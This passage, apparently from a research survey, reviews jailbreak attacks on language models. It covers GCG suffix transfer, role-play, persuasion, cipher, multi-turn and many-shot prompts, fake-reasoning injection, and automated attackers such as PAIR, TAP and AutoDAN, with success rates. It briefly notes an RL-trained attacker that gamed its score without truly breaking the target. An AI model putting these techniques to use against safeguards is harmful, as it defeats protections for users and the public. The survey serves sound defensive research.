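| "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of these four | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The 84% doesn't appear in the table, and another passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The high figures come from the table's last row, which counts a request as broken if any of four attack strings worked. The PaLM-2 figure also counts a success if any of eight sampled replies was harmful. This is a reasonable way to measure risk, because an attacker can also try several suffixes, but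 it overstates what one universal suffix can do. The best single suffix on GPT-4 reached 34.5%.

GPT-3.5 was the easiest target, and Zou and colleagues suggested this was because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's replies, which made it partly a copy of the model under attack. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) offers some support. It trained student models to imitate teacher models in three pairs, and at least one class of jailbreaks then transferred more often within each pair. Claude 2's low rate might also be partly due to a filter that seemed to screen messages in its chat interface.

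### Disputes over transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the optimisation on Vicuna and Guanaco and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured success as the increase in the rate of harmful replies compared with using no suffix. For Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of the Starling chatbot, the average increase was zero. Suffixes optimised on either Llama-2 7B or Llama-2 13B didn't transfer to the other. They reproduced the reported transfer to GPT-3.5, but found little transfer to GPT-4.

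The most resistant models had all gone through preference training, such as RLHF. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers were easier to break, even if they refused plain requests. Meade and colleagues trained one such model on the replies of Llama-2's chat version. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain harmful requests, yet GCG broke it within a few steps. But preference training can't fully explain the pattern, because GPT-3.5 also had it and was less resistant. This makes the guess about Vicuna more plausible.

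The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Zou and colleagues highlighted the best of several suffixes, while Meade and colleagues averaged over repeated runs and used a stricter judge. Many of the suffixes in the later study were also weak on the models they were optimised on. Those optimised on Llama-2 13B raised its rate of harmful replies by only four percentage points on average, and a suffix that fails on its source model is poor evidence about transfer. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

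Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked which suffixes carry over. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, giving 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They then measured how far a suffix pushes the activations away from the refusal direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{push}} = \langle \mathbf{a}_{\text{request}}, \mathbf{r} \rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}_{\text{request + suffix}}, \mathbf{r} \rangle.$$

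On three of the four models, this push was the best predictor of whether a suffix would work on a request it wasn't made for. A push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on a Qwen model and about three on Llama 3.2. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original one predicted very little.

There is less evidence on transfer between models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama, and transfers from Qwen to Llama were too rare to analyse. The size of the push is a good predictor of success, but rewarding a larger push during the search hasn't yet produced a strong attack. It raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

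More optimisation can reduce transfer. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the 500 steps and then declined, although the loss on the source models stayed low. *AnchorRep* (2026) found a similar effect when suffixes were transferred between requests on Mistral 7B. Suffixes with a high final loss worked on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a low final loss.

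### From small open models to frontier systems

In recent tests, optimised suffixes have mostly transferred poorly to leading closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which improves on GCG, reached an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a suffix optimised on Vicuna, but its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested newer systems with prompt injections instead of jailbreaks. They planted GCG strings in material such as emails to make an AI agent take an unauthorised action. The transfer test included only cases where the attack had worked at least once on the source model, Qwen3-4B. Strings optimised across many tasks succeeded 47.5% of the time on that model, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. They succeeded less than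 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These four closed models all date from 2025, and triggering a specific action is a different goal from obtaining a harmful answer.

*JailBound* (November 2026) found much the same order for jailbreaks. Its prompts, optimised on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, succeeded 55.8% of the time on a Mistral model. Success rates were lowest on Anthropic and OpenAI systems, with Gemini models in between.

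Better search methods might improve transfer. Using gradients from several models at once usually requires the models to split text into tokens in the same way, which limits which source models can be combined. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) avoids this restriction and reports better transfer to closed systems. Weak transfer to a target doesn't mean the target is robust. An attack by Hofer and colleagues that queried GPT-5 directly succeeded in at least one of four attempts on 30% of the test cases.

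### Reusing a saved list of suffixes

Even a small change to a model can stop a suffix from working. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train to adjust a model. *Snare* (2026) optimised suffixes on several models and found that their success rate fell to zero on versions of those models with adapters.

A developer who runs last year's suffixes on a new model may therefore see nearly all of them fail, even if the new model is no harder to break. Any suffix that still works reveals a real weakness. If none work, the developer has to rerun the search on the new weights to learn much about how vulnerable the model is to suffix attacks.

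## Jailbreak prompts written by people

Someone without a model's weights can't run GCG on it, but can still reword a request, disguise it or argue for it. People began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022, months before Zou and colleagues published GCG. Unlike a GCG suffix, most of these prompts make sense to a reader, so it is easier to guess why they work.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

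Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks. They called the first competing objectives. A chatbot is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. The model tends to comply because the instruction looks harmless, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening.

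The researchers tried this on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from the developers' own safety tests. GPT-4 complied with seven of them, but with only two when the required opening was just "Hello!". Another prompt banned words that usually appear in refusals, and GPT-4 complied with eight requests. When the researchers reversed those rules, it complied with none. These numbers are small, but in both comparisons GPT-4 complied more often with the original prompt than with the altered one.

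The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Developers train a model on far more kinds of text than they use to teach it refusals, so it may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into what looks like random letters and digits. When they encoded the 32 requests and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 11 and Claude v1.3 with 12. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, complied with one and gave unclear replies to 29, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. The newer models' greater ability made them easier to attack in this way.

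The strongest prompt combined both ideas and succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 81% of those to Claude. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model.

Wei and colleagues couldn't examine how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. It is also easy to attribute almost any successful jailbreak to one of the causes afterwards. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for particular failures are not understood well enough. The causes are more useful when researchers use them to predict which attacks will survive a particular fix.

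### Role-play and persuasion

A role-play prompt asks the model to play a character who ignores the rules. The best known is DAN, short for "do anything now", which gives detailed instructions for playing the character and requires every reply to start with a label. Other prompts invent an authority, such as a developer mode that supposedly lifts the model's restrictions. Both kinds of prompt are fairly good examples of competing objectives, because the attacker uses the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.

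Wei and colleagues found that one popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of their requests to GPT-4 but on none of those to Claude v1.3. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and Claude even refused a harmless question inside these prompts. But any such training did little against other kinds of attack, which succeeded on all 32 requests.

Persuasion leaves the request readable and adds a reason to comply. In one well-known case, a Reddit user obtained a bomb recipe with an emotional appeal about a grandmother. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 techniques from social science, including expert endorsement, flattery and threats. They trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests using these techniques. Within ten trials, more than 92% of the attacks succeeded on Llama-2 7B, GPT-3.5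 and GPT-4. Allowing ten trials can raise the success rate considerably, since independent attempts with a 22% chance each would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. Because a machine wrote the prompts, the study tests persuasion techniques rather than the skill of human persuaders.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) attributes the effect of persuasion to training on human dialogue, from which models pick up patterns of social influence. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies claims of an educational or research purpose as competing objectives. This seems right, but persuasion is hard to train away because some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, and the chatbot usually can't check.

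### Ciphers and rare languages

Translation tests mismatched generalisation more cleanly because it changes the language of a request but not its meaning. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that harmful requests succeeded less than 1% of the time in English but nearly half the time in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several such languages succeeded on about 79% of requests. For each language with more training text available, the success rate was below 15%.

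The attack was less effective in Hmong and Guarani, where GPT-4's replies were more often unclear. As with Base64, the attack works only if the model understands the language well enough to give a useful answer but its safety training doesn't carry over to that language. Better language skills could therefore make new attacks possible unless refusals improve too. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that a filter can't recognise a harmful request written in Base64 if it can't decode it.

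### Escalation over several turns

An attacker can also spread a request over several turns of a conversation. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, call their version Crescendo. The attacker starts with an innocent question about the topic and asks for a little more each time, referring back to the model's own replies. They compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small favour makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

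They tried ten tasks on seven models by hand, with at most four attempts per task. The tasks ranged from a rant full of swearing to a recipe for methamphetamine. They failed in one of the 70 combinations of task and model, although in two others a separate filter caught the output. When a model refused, they usually edited the question and resubmitted it, which removed the refusal from the conversation.

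To see which turns mattered, the researchers tested a mild example on Llama-2 70B. They asked first for a history of English profanity, then for a history of one swear word, and finally for a paragraph using "it". They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the reply would open with "Sure" rather than "I". The estimate was 99.9% with all three questions and 17.3% without the first. It was below 1% when the last question referred to the swear word directly, even after the same two turns. The attack depended on the model's earlier text to supply what the attacker didn't say.

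Both of Wei and colleagues' causes could be at work here, though the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The model's tendency to continue a conversation in the same direction competes with refusal. Developers also often train models to refuse using short exchanges with a single request, so a long conversation may be unfamiliar to the model.

### Hundreds of example dialogues

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker pastes into one prompt a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the real question at the end. The attack became practical when developers increased the amount of text a model can take in. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) puts the limit at about 4,000 tokens in early 2023 and a million or more for some models a year later.

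In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. People could write the examples by hand, but the researchers used a model without refusal training to write them. The examples didn't have to cover the topic of the final question as long as they were varied. For a question about deception, examples about many other topics worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples only about discrimination failed.

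The attack's strength followed a power law. With n examples,

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful reply})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

C measures how hard the attack is at the start, α how quickly extra examples help, and K the level at which they stop helping. With invented values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, a harmful reply has a typical probability of 0.03% with one example, 14% with 16 and 61% with 256. Ordinary safety training raised C in the experiments but didn't lower α. If C doubles to 16, the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to get back to 61%, which is still possible if the model accepts a prompt that long.

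Performance on harmless tasks also improved according to power laws as the number of examples grew, which suggests that the attack uses the model's general ability to learn from examples in the prompt. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same relationship for the attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Long enough prompts still worked on models that Anil and colleagues had trained to resist the attack. Competing objectives therefore seems the better explanation, since training should have helped more if the prompts worked only because they were unfamiliar. Anthropic had more success with methods that classify and modify a prompt before the model receives it, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

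### Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely heavily on style to distinguish their own words from the user's. Many recent models write out their reasoning inside special markers before they answer. The researchers wrote fake reasoning that ended in a decision to comply, and put it in the user's message. They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests, with no access to the weights and no retries. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the fake reasoning, the success rate was above 80% on three models and 17% to 52% on the other three, all versions of GPT-5.

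They then had another model rewrite the fake reasoning so that it made the same argument but no longer resembled the target's reasoning, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. Even if the rewriting made the argument less convincing, that seems unlikely to explain the drop, because absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones.

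The researchers also trained a simple classifier on a model's activations, using identical web text placed inside different role markers so that it could learn only the markers' effect. When they applied it to the attacks, the average probability it assigned to text being the model's own reasoning was 79% for the forged reasoning and 68% for the genuine reasoning. After the rewriting, the average for the forged reasoning was 29%. Across 626 attempts grouped by classifier score, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest.

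This is good evidence about fake reasoning and, from a further test on 1,000 prompt injections, about fake user commands. Ye and colleagues ran the classifier on only four models, with 20 to 120 billion weights, and they leave open whether the same explanation applies to other jailbreaks. It plausibly applies to many-shot attacks, because when Anil and colleagues replaced the usual user and assistant labels in the invented dialogue, the model's internal representations of the new labels gradually came to resemble those of the real ones.

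### Prompts shared online in 2023

Most of these experiments used prompts that researchers had designed. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, instead collected 15,140 prompts that the public had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 jailbreaks among them, most of which users had labelled as jailbreaks. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

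The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Most of these (79%) posted only one, but 28 kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user posted 36 jailbreaks over about eight months. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. The average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt, but longer prompts weren't clearly more successful.

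The researchers grouped the prompts by similarity and tested five from each of the 11 largest groups. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 68.5%. This figure overstates the prompts' effect, because the model answered 41.0% of the test questions without a jailbreak, including nearly all the questions about political lobbying. For questions about illegal activity, the prompts raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

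The same prompts averaged 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Many of them therefore worked for months and then failed at about the same time. The November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the failed prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had added something to recognise them. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised the average to 34%, so the new safeguard depended partly on their wording. The paper also reports that one highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days, but that doesn't show how long it worked.

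### People against defended models in 2024

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested whether people could break defences that had done well against automated attacks. They hired experienced red-teamers, who look for a system's weaknesses on behalf of its developer or a client. The researchers tested four defences on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, using 240 harmful requests. RR and Cygnet disrupt the model's internal activations when harmful content appears, LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations, and DeRTa trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

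Each red-teamer had 30 minutes per request and saw only a chat window. If the first got a partial answer, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. A success needed the approval of a human reviewer and then of GPT-4o. The success rates in percent were:

| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
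| LAT | 75.4 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| DeRTa | 87.9 | 35.0 | 68.3 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers' paper and may involve a different system prompt, so that row isn't a direct comparison. DeRTa had already failed against automated attacks. But against RR and LAT, people succeeded six to eight times as often as all six programs combined, even though two of the programs, including GCG, had access to the weights. Successful human attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

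Li and colleagues warn against reading this as a contest between people and machines. The people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of their successes took more than one turn, while every program had to succeed with a single message. A later experiment in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) suggests that this difference accounts for much of the gap. An automated version of Crescendo scored 54.2% against a model with the same kind of defence as RR, close to the human result. But the tasks were different, and the model that graded the replies sometimes misjudged them. Nasr and colleagues made a larger comparison in a red-teaming contest with 500 people.

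### Red-teaming current systems

Both of these studies tested models that are now old. On current systems, red-teamers often look for universal jailbreaks, which is harder than spending half an hour on each request. In the *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tests, participants looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight harmful questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

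*AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On the first two models, a search guided by experts found roughly ten times as many as a random search, so human knowledge still made a large difference.

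The best models still give some harmful answers. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports an automated campaign with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. The campaign obtained 620 harmful replies from Fable 5 and 1,315 from Opus 4.8. These totals include only replies that at least four of five judge models confirmed as harmful. The models differed mainly in their resistance to persuasion.

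Ciphers, which disguise a request, also clearly remained useful long after the original DAN prompts had stopped spreading. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of them involve ciphers. The 28 were chosen to cover a range of techniques, so the proportion doesn't show how common ciphers are.

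### What people do that optimisers do not

Li and colleagues' red-teamers read the model's replies and changed their approach, whereas GCG takes no account of why the model refused. Some noticed that RR produced gibberish when certain words came up, so they gave the model new words for the same things. One had relied on a game of opposites to break Cygnet but found it rarely worked on LAT, so they switched to asking for a particular tone. A person can also recognise a partial answer and ask for the rest, which a program that only scores the first few words of a reply can't do.

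This flexibility makes the results hard to reproduce. Li and colleagues used at least six people per defence, but the group changed, its members varied in skill, and they had a time limit rather than a message limit. Another team with the same instructions might get a noticeably different success rate. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied 92 people with varied expertise as they wrote jailbreaks, then used the findings to build an automatic generator. The generator is easier to rerun, but it repeats only the parts of the process that its designers could write down.

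Researchers also withhold some of what others would need to repeat the attacks. Wei and colleagues left out their strongest prompts, and Li and colleagues removed the models' replies and some sensitive conversations before releasing 537 successful jailbreaks. Even a complete transcript would be of limited use on another model, because the attacker's later messages respond to the original model's replies. A new model will probably reply differently, and those messages will then no longer fit the conversation.

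## Automated attacks that need no gradients

A program that reads each reply before writing its next message can adapt to a new model, so a developer can rerun the same attack after every update. These programs also need less access than GCG. Most only send text and read the replies, though some also use the model's next-token probabilities.

### The shared loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most automated attacks as a loop of four steps. The program proposes one or more prompts, scores the target model's response to each, selects the most promising, and updates how it makes the next proposals. In GCG, the gradient guides the proposals and the loss is the score. Without a gradient, the attacker has to generate proposals with another language model, by recombining old prompts, or at random, and has to base the score on something they can observe.

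### Attacker models that rewrite prompts

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, a method that uses one language model, the attacker, to write jailbreak prompts for another, the target. The attacker's instructions state the forbidden request and suggest an approach, such as role-play or an appeal to authority. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model decides whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the attacker receives the answer and the judge's score, writes a short note on what to improve, and tries again. Each attempt starts a new conversation, so the target receives only the latest prompt.

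PAIR ran 30 of these exchanges for each request, with up to three attempts in each, or 90 queries at most. Across 100 requests, it succeeded on 88% with Vicuna, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama-2 and none with Claude 2.1. A jailbreak for Vicuna cost about three cents and took 34 seconds, compared with 1.8 hours for GCG.

The "twenty queries" in the title refers to successful attacks. PAIR averaged 24 queries when it broke GPT-4, but it used 90 on each request where it failed. Including those failures, it used about 120 queries per jailbreak of GPT-4 and about 2,200 per jailbreak of Llama-2, both still far below GCG's 256,000.

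More capable attacker models did not necessarily succeed more often. Against Vicuna, the open model Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, a small Vicuna model on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because its own safety training interfered and because it was harder to keep to the required format.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into a method called TAP, which explores several rewrites of each prompt. Each round has four stages:

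1. The attacker writes four variations of every prompt it has kept.
2. An evaluator model removes variations that no longer ask for the forbidden information.
3. The program sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. Otherwise, the program keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and starts another round, up to ten in total.

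The second stage matters because an attacker model can get an answer by changing the question. In an example from Mehrotra and colleagues, a request about cutting down a stop sign becomes one about repairing a fallen stop sign.

In a test of 50 requests, TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on 90% of them with an average of 29 queries, compared with 60% and 40 queries for PAIR. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84%. Without the check for prompts that had changed the original question, its success rate there fell to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled. With only one variation per prompt, the rate fell to 48%, even after repeated runs that used more queries than the full method. On Llama-2, TAP succeeded on only 4% of requests and PAIR on none.

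The attack also needed a good evaluator. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 84% to 4%. The weaker evaluator repeatedly marked attempts as successful too early, which stopped the search.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on TAP, which it describes as a beam search, a search that carries a fixed number of the best candidates from one round to the next.

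### Genetic search over readable prompts

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines parts of the better ones and makes occasional random changes. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied this to whole jailbreak prompts. It started from a DAN-style prompt written by a person and used GPT-4 to reword it into a varied population.

The score S of a prompt is the log-probability that the target will open with "Sure, here is how to", followed by the request. The top 10% of prompts survive unchanged. The program draws parents for the remaining places, choosing prompt i with probability

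$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

Since S is a logarithm, $e^{S_i}$ is the probability of the agreeable opening. A prompt that makes this opening twice as likely is therefore twice as likely to become a parent. Two parents swap sentences half the time, and GPT-4 again rewords 1% of the resulting prompts. The program also gives each word the average score of the prompts that contain it, and uses high-scoring words to replace their near-synonyms elsewhere.

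Within 100 rounds, AutoDAN got past Llama-2's refusals on 61% of requests, compared with 45% for GCG and 2% for the original handwritten prompt. Its prompts also read much more naturally than GCG's, with an average perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) of 54, compared with 1,028. AutoDAN prompts made on Llama-2 worked 66% of the time on GPT-3.5, compared with 17% for GCG, but both methods succeeded less than 1% of the time on GPT-4.

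AutoDAN needs no gradients, but it needs the probability that the target's reply will begin with particular words, which many commercial services don't reveal. GPTFuzzer, another method from 2023, also uses a language model to modify human-written jailbreaks, but it needs only the target's replies. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that GPTFuzzer has to start from jailbreaks that already work.

Nasr and colleagues built a more recent genetic search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes changes after reading earlier attempts, the target's outputs and a critic model's scores. They used it for prompt injections, with up to 800 queries per case. Against models with no added defence, it succeeded in every case on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries per successful search, and in 75% of cases on GPT-5 Mini, with a median of 58. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so the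 researchers expect running several searches side by side to help more than running one for longer.

### Random search with output probabilities

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used a much simpler search. They placed each request in a handwritten template and added a 25-token suffix. At each step, the program changed a few neighbouring tokens at random and kept the change if it raised the log-probability that the reply would begin with "Sure". The search could run for up to 10,000 steps and restart up to ten times, but one run was usually enough.

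This worked on all 50 test requests for Llama-2, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and several other models. PAIR and TAP had almost always failed on Llama-2, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using probabilities, because random search had a far larger budget and the researchers adapted the attack to each model. The template also contributed. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded on every request.

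The attack depends on what a developer's interface returns. Claude's interface didn't provide log-probabilities, so the researchers couldn't run the search there. Instead, they prefilled Claude's reply or reused an attack from another model, and again succeeded on all 50 requests. Two earlier attacks relied on a setting in OpenAI's interface that let users shift the reported probabilities, and stopped working when OpenAI changed it.

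### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The attacker in PAIR learns only within one exchange. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so after a prompt succeeds, the attacker is more likely to generate similar prompts in later attempts.

Nasr and colleagues started with a model that had no safety training. In each session, it made five attempts at a target, reading the reply and the score after each, and the best score counted. They ran 32 sessions per case and updated the weights with an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each session's score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

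$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes the prompts from sessions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If one session scores 1 and the other 31 score 0, $A_i$ is 5.6 for the successful session and −0.2 for each of the rest.

The trained attacker can learn to earn high scores without breaking the target. In one test, the attacker had to make the target output a particular term. It learned to write a string many times, which made the target likely to repeat it. This earned a high score but revealed little about the target's security.

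A small model can jailbreak a much larger one. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, describes attacker models with one billion weights that did this after being trained with reinforcement learning. They used strategies that people can understand, such as repetition and asking the target to continue a text.

### Reasoning models as attackers

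Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which lets them plan an attack in text the target never sees. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four such models a single set of instructions and a harmful goal, then left each to hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets. Unlike in PAIR, the targets saw the whole conversation. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5, and only a 5, meaning detailed guidance a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

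The overall success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of 70 requests. A request counts as a success if any of the four attackers got a score of 5 from any of the nine targets, so each request had 36 chances. If each chance independently succeeded 10% of the time, the overall rate would be almost the same. The rates for individual models are more informative. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Among the targets, at least one attacker succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61%, o4-mini on 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%.

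When the researchers made the requests directly, no target gave a top-scoring answer to more than 4% of them. The conversations clearly helped, although each target got the plain request only once and faced four ten-turn conversations in the main test. The study is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning itself, because it did not test any attackers without reasoning. As an attacker, Qwen3 often failed because it told the target its strategy or switched to defending against the jailbreak.

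Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models could undo the safety training of earlier ones. Their experiment makes this plausible but doesn't measure a trend across generations. The attacking models mostly used persuasion techniques that the researchers had listed in their instructions, so people supplied part of the strategy.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, using an attacker that they don't describe as a reasoning model. A model with 70 billion weights ran Crescendo, the gradual escalation described earlier, against Llama 3.1 8B and succeeded on 149 of 200 requests, in about three turns on average. The other 51 runs crashed because the attacker's prompt grew too long. Every run that finished therefore succeeded, but the crashes may have removed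 some of the harder requests.

### When the target refuses everything

The methods differ most in what they can learn from a failed attempt:

| Method | Access needed | Typical number of queries | Readable result? | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Text only | 10 to 56 per success, 90 at most | Yes | Target's reply and a judge's verdict |
| TAP | Text only | 12 to 116 per request on average | Yes | Target's reply and a score from 1 to 10 |
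| AutoDAN | Output probabilities | Up to 100 rounds, each testing a whole population | Yes | Probability of an agreeable opening |
| Random search | Output probabilities | Up to 10,000 steps per run | Template yes, suffix no | Probability of "Sure" |
| Reinforcement learning (Nasr and colleagues) | Text, plus probabilities for some scores | 160 per case for each set of 32 sessions | Mostly | Target's reply and a numerical score |
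| Reasoning model | Text only | Up to 10 turns per conversation | Yes | Target's reply |

Suppose a jailbreak needs ten particular changes to a prompt, and a random attempt at each has a 1% chance of being right. If the attacker can tell when a change helps, finding all ten takes about 1,000 attempts. If the target gives the same refusal until all ten are in place, it takes about $10^{20}$ attempts. Output probabilities are so useful to an attacker because they can reveal progress even while the target keeps refusing.

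Reinforcement learning has the same problem. If all 32 sessions receive the same score, none is better than average and the attacker learns nothing. With a 1% chance of success per session and no credit for near misses, that would happen in about 72% of groups.

Nasr and colleagues say that scoring attempts only as success or failure essentially turns a search into random guessing. But Mehrotra and colleagues found that TAP succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo when its evaluator gave only a yes or no, slightly more than the 84% with scores from 1 to 10. The attacker could still read the replies, however, and usually succeeded within a couple of dozen queries. PAIR found most of its jailbreaks on the first or second attempt in an exchange, which also suggests that trying many different openings helped more than carefully refining each one. Best-of-N, an attack that sends many random variations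 of a request, uses no feedback.

Feedback matters more when the target model rarely complies. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that AutoDAN performed poorly on Llama-2 with a strong system prompt, and compared this to a gradient that has almost vanished. One way around this problem is to find a suffix for a simple request and use it as the starting point for harder ones, which Andriushchenko and colleagues found greatly improved success on many models.

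A long run of failed attempts can also end suddenly. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against one prompt-injection detector, its early attempts all received similarly low scores. Midway through training, a few got partly past the detector, and the attacker quickly refined them into a reliable attack. A tester whose budget ran out before then would have reported that the detector worked.

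## Benchmark tests with fixed perturbations

A perturbation benchmark involves no search, so its result doesn't depend on how long an attacker kept trying. However, it covers only the changes the tester thought of in advance. Perturbation benchmarks measure sensitivity to wording and tolerance of noisy text. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) treats resistance to attack as a separate dimension of robustness.

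### How to build one

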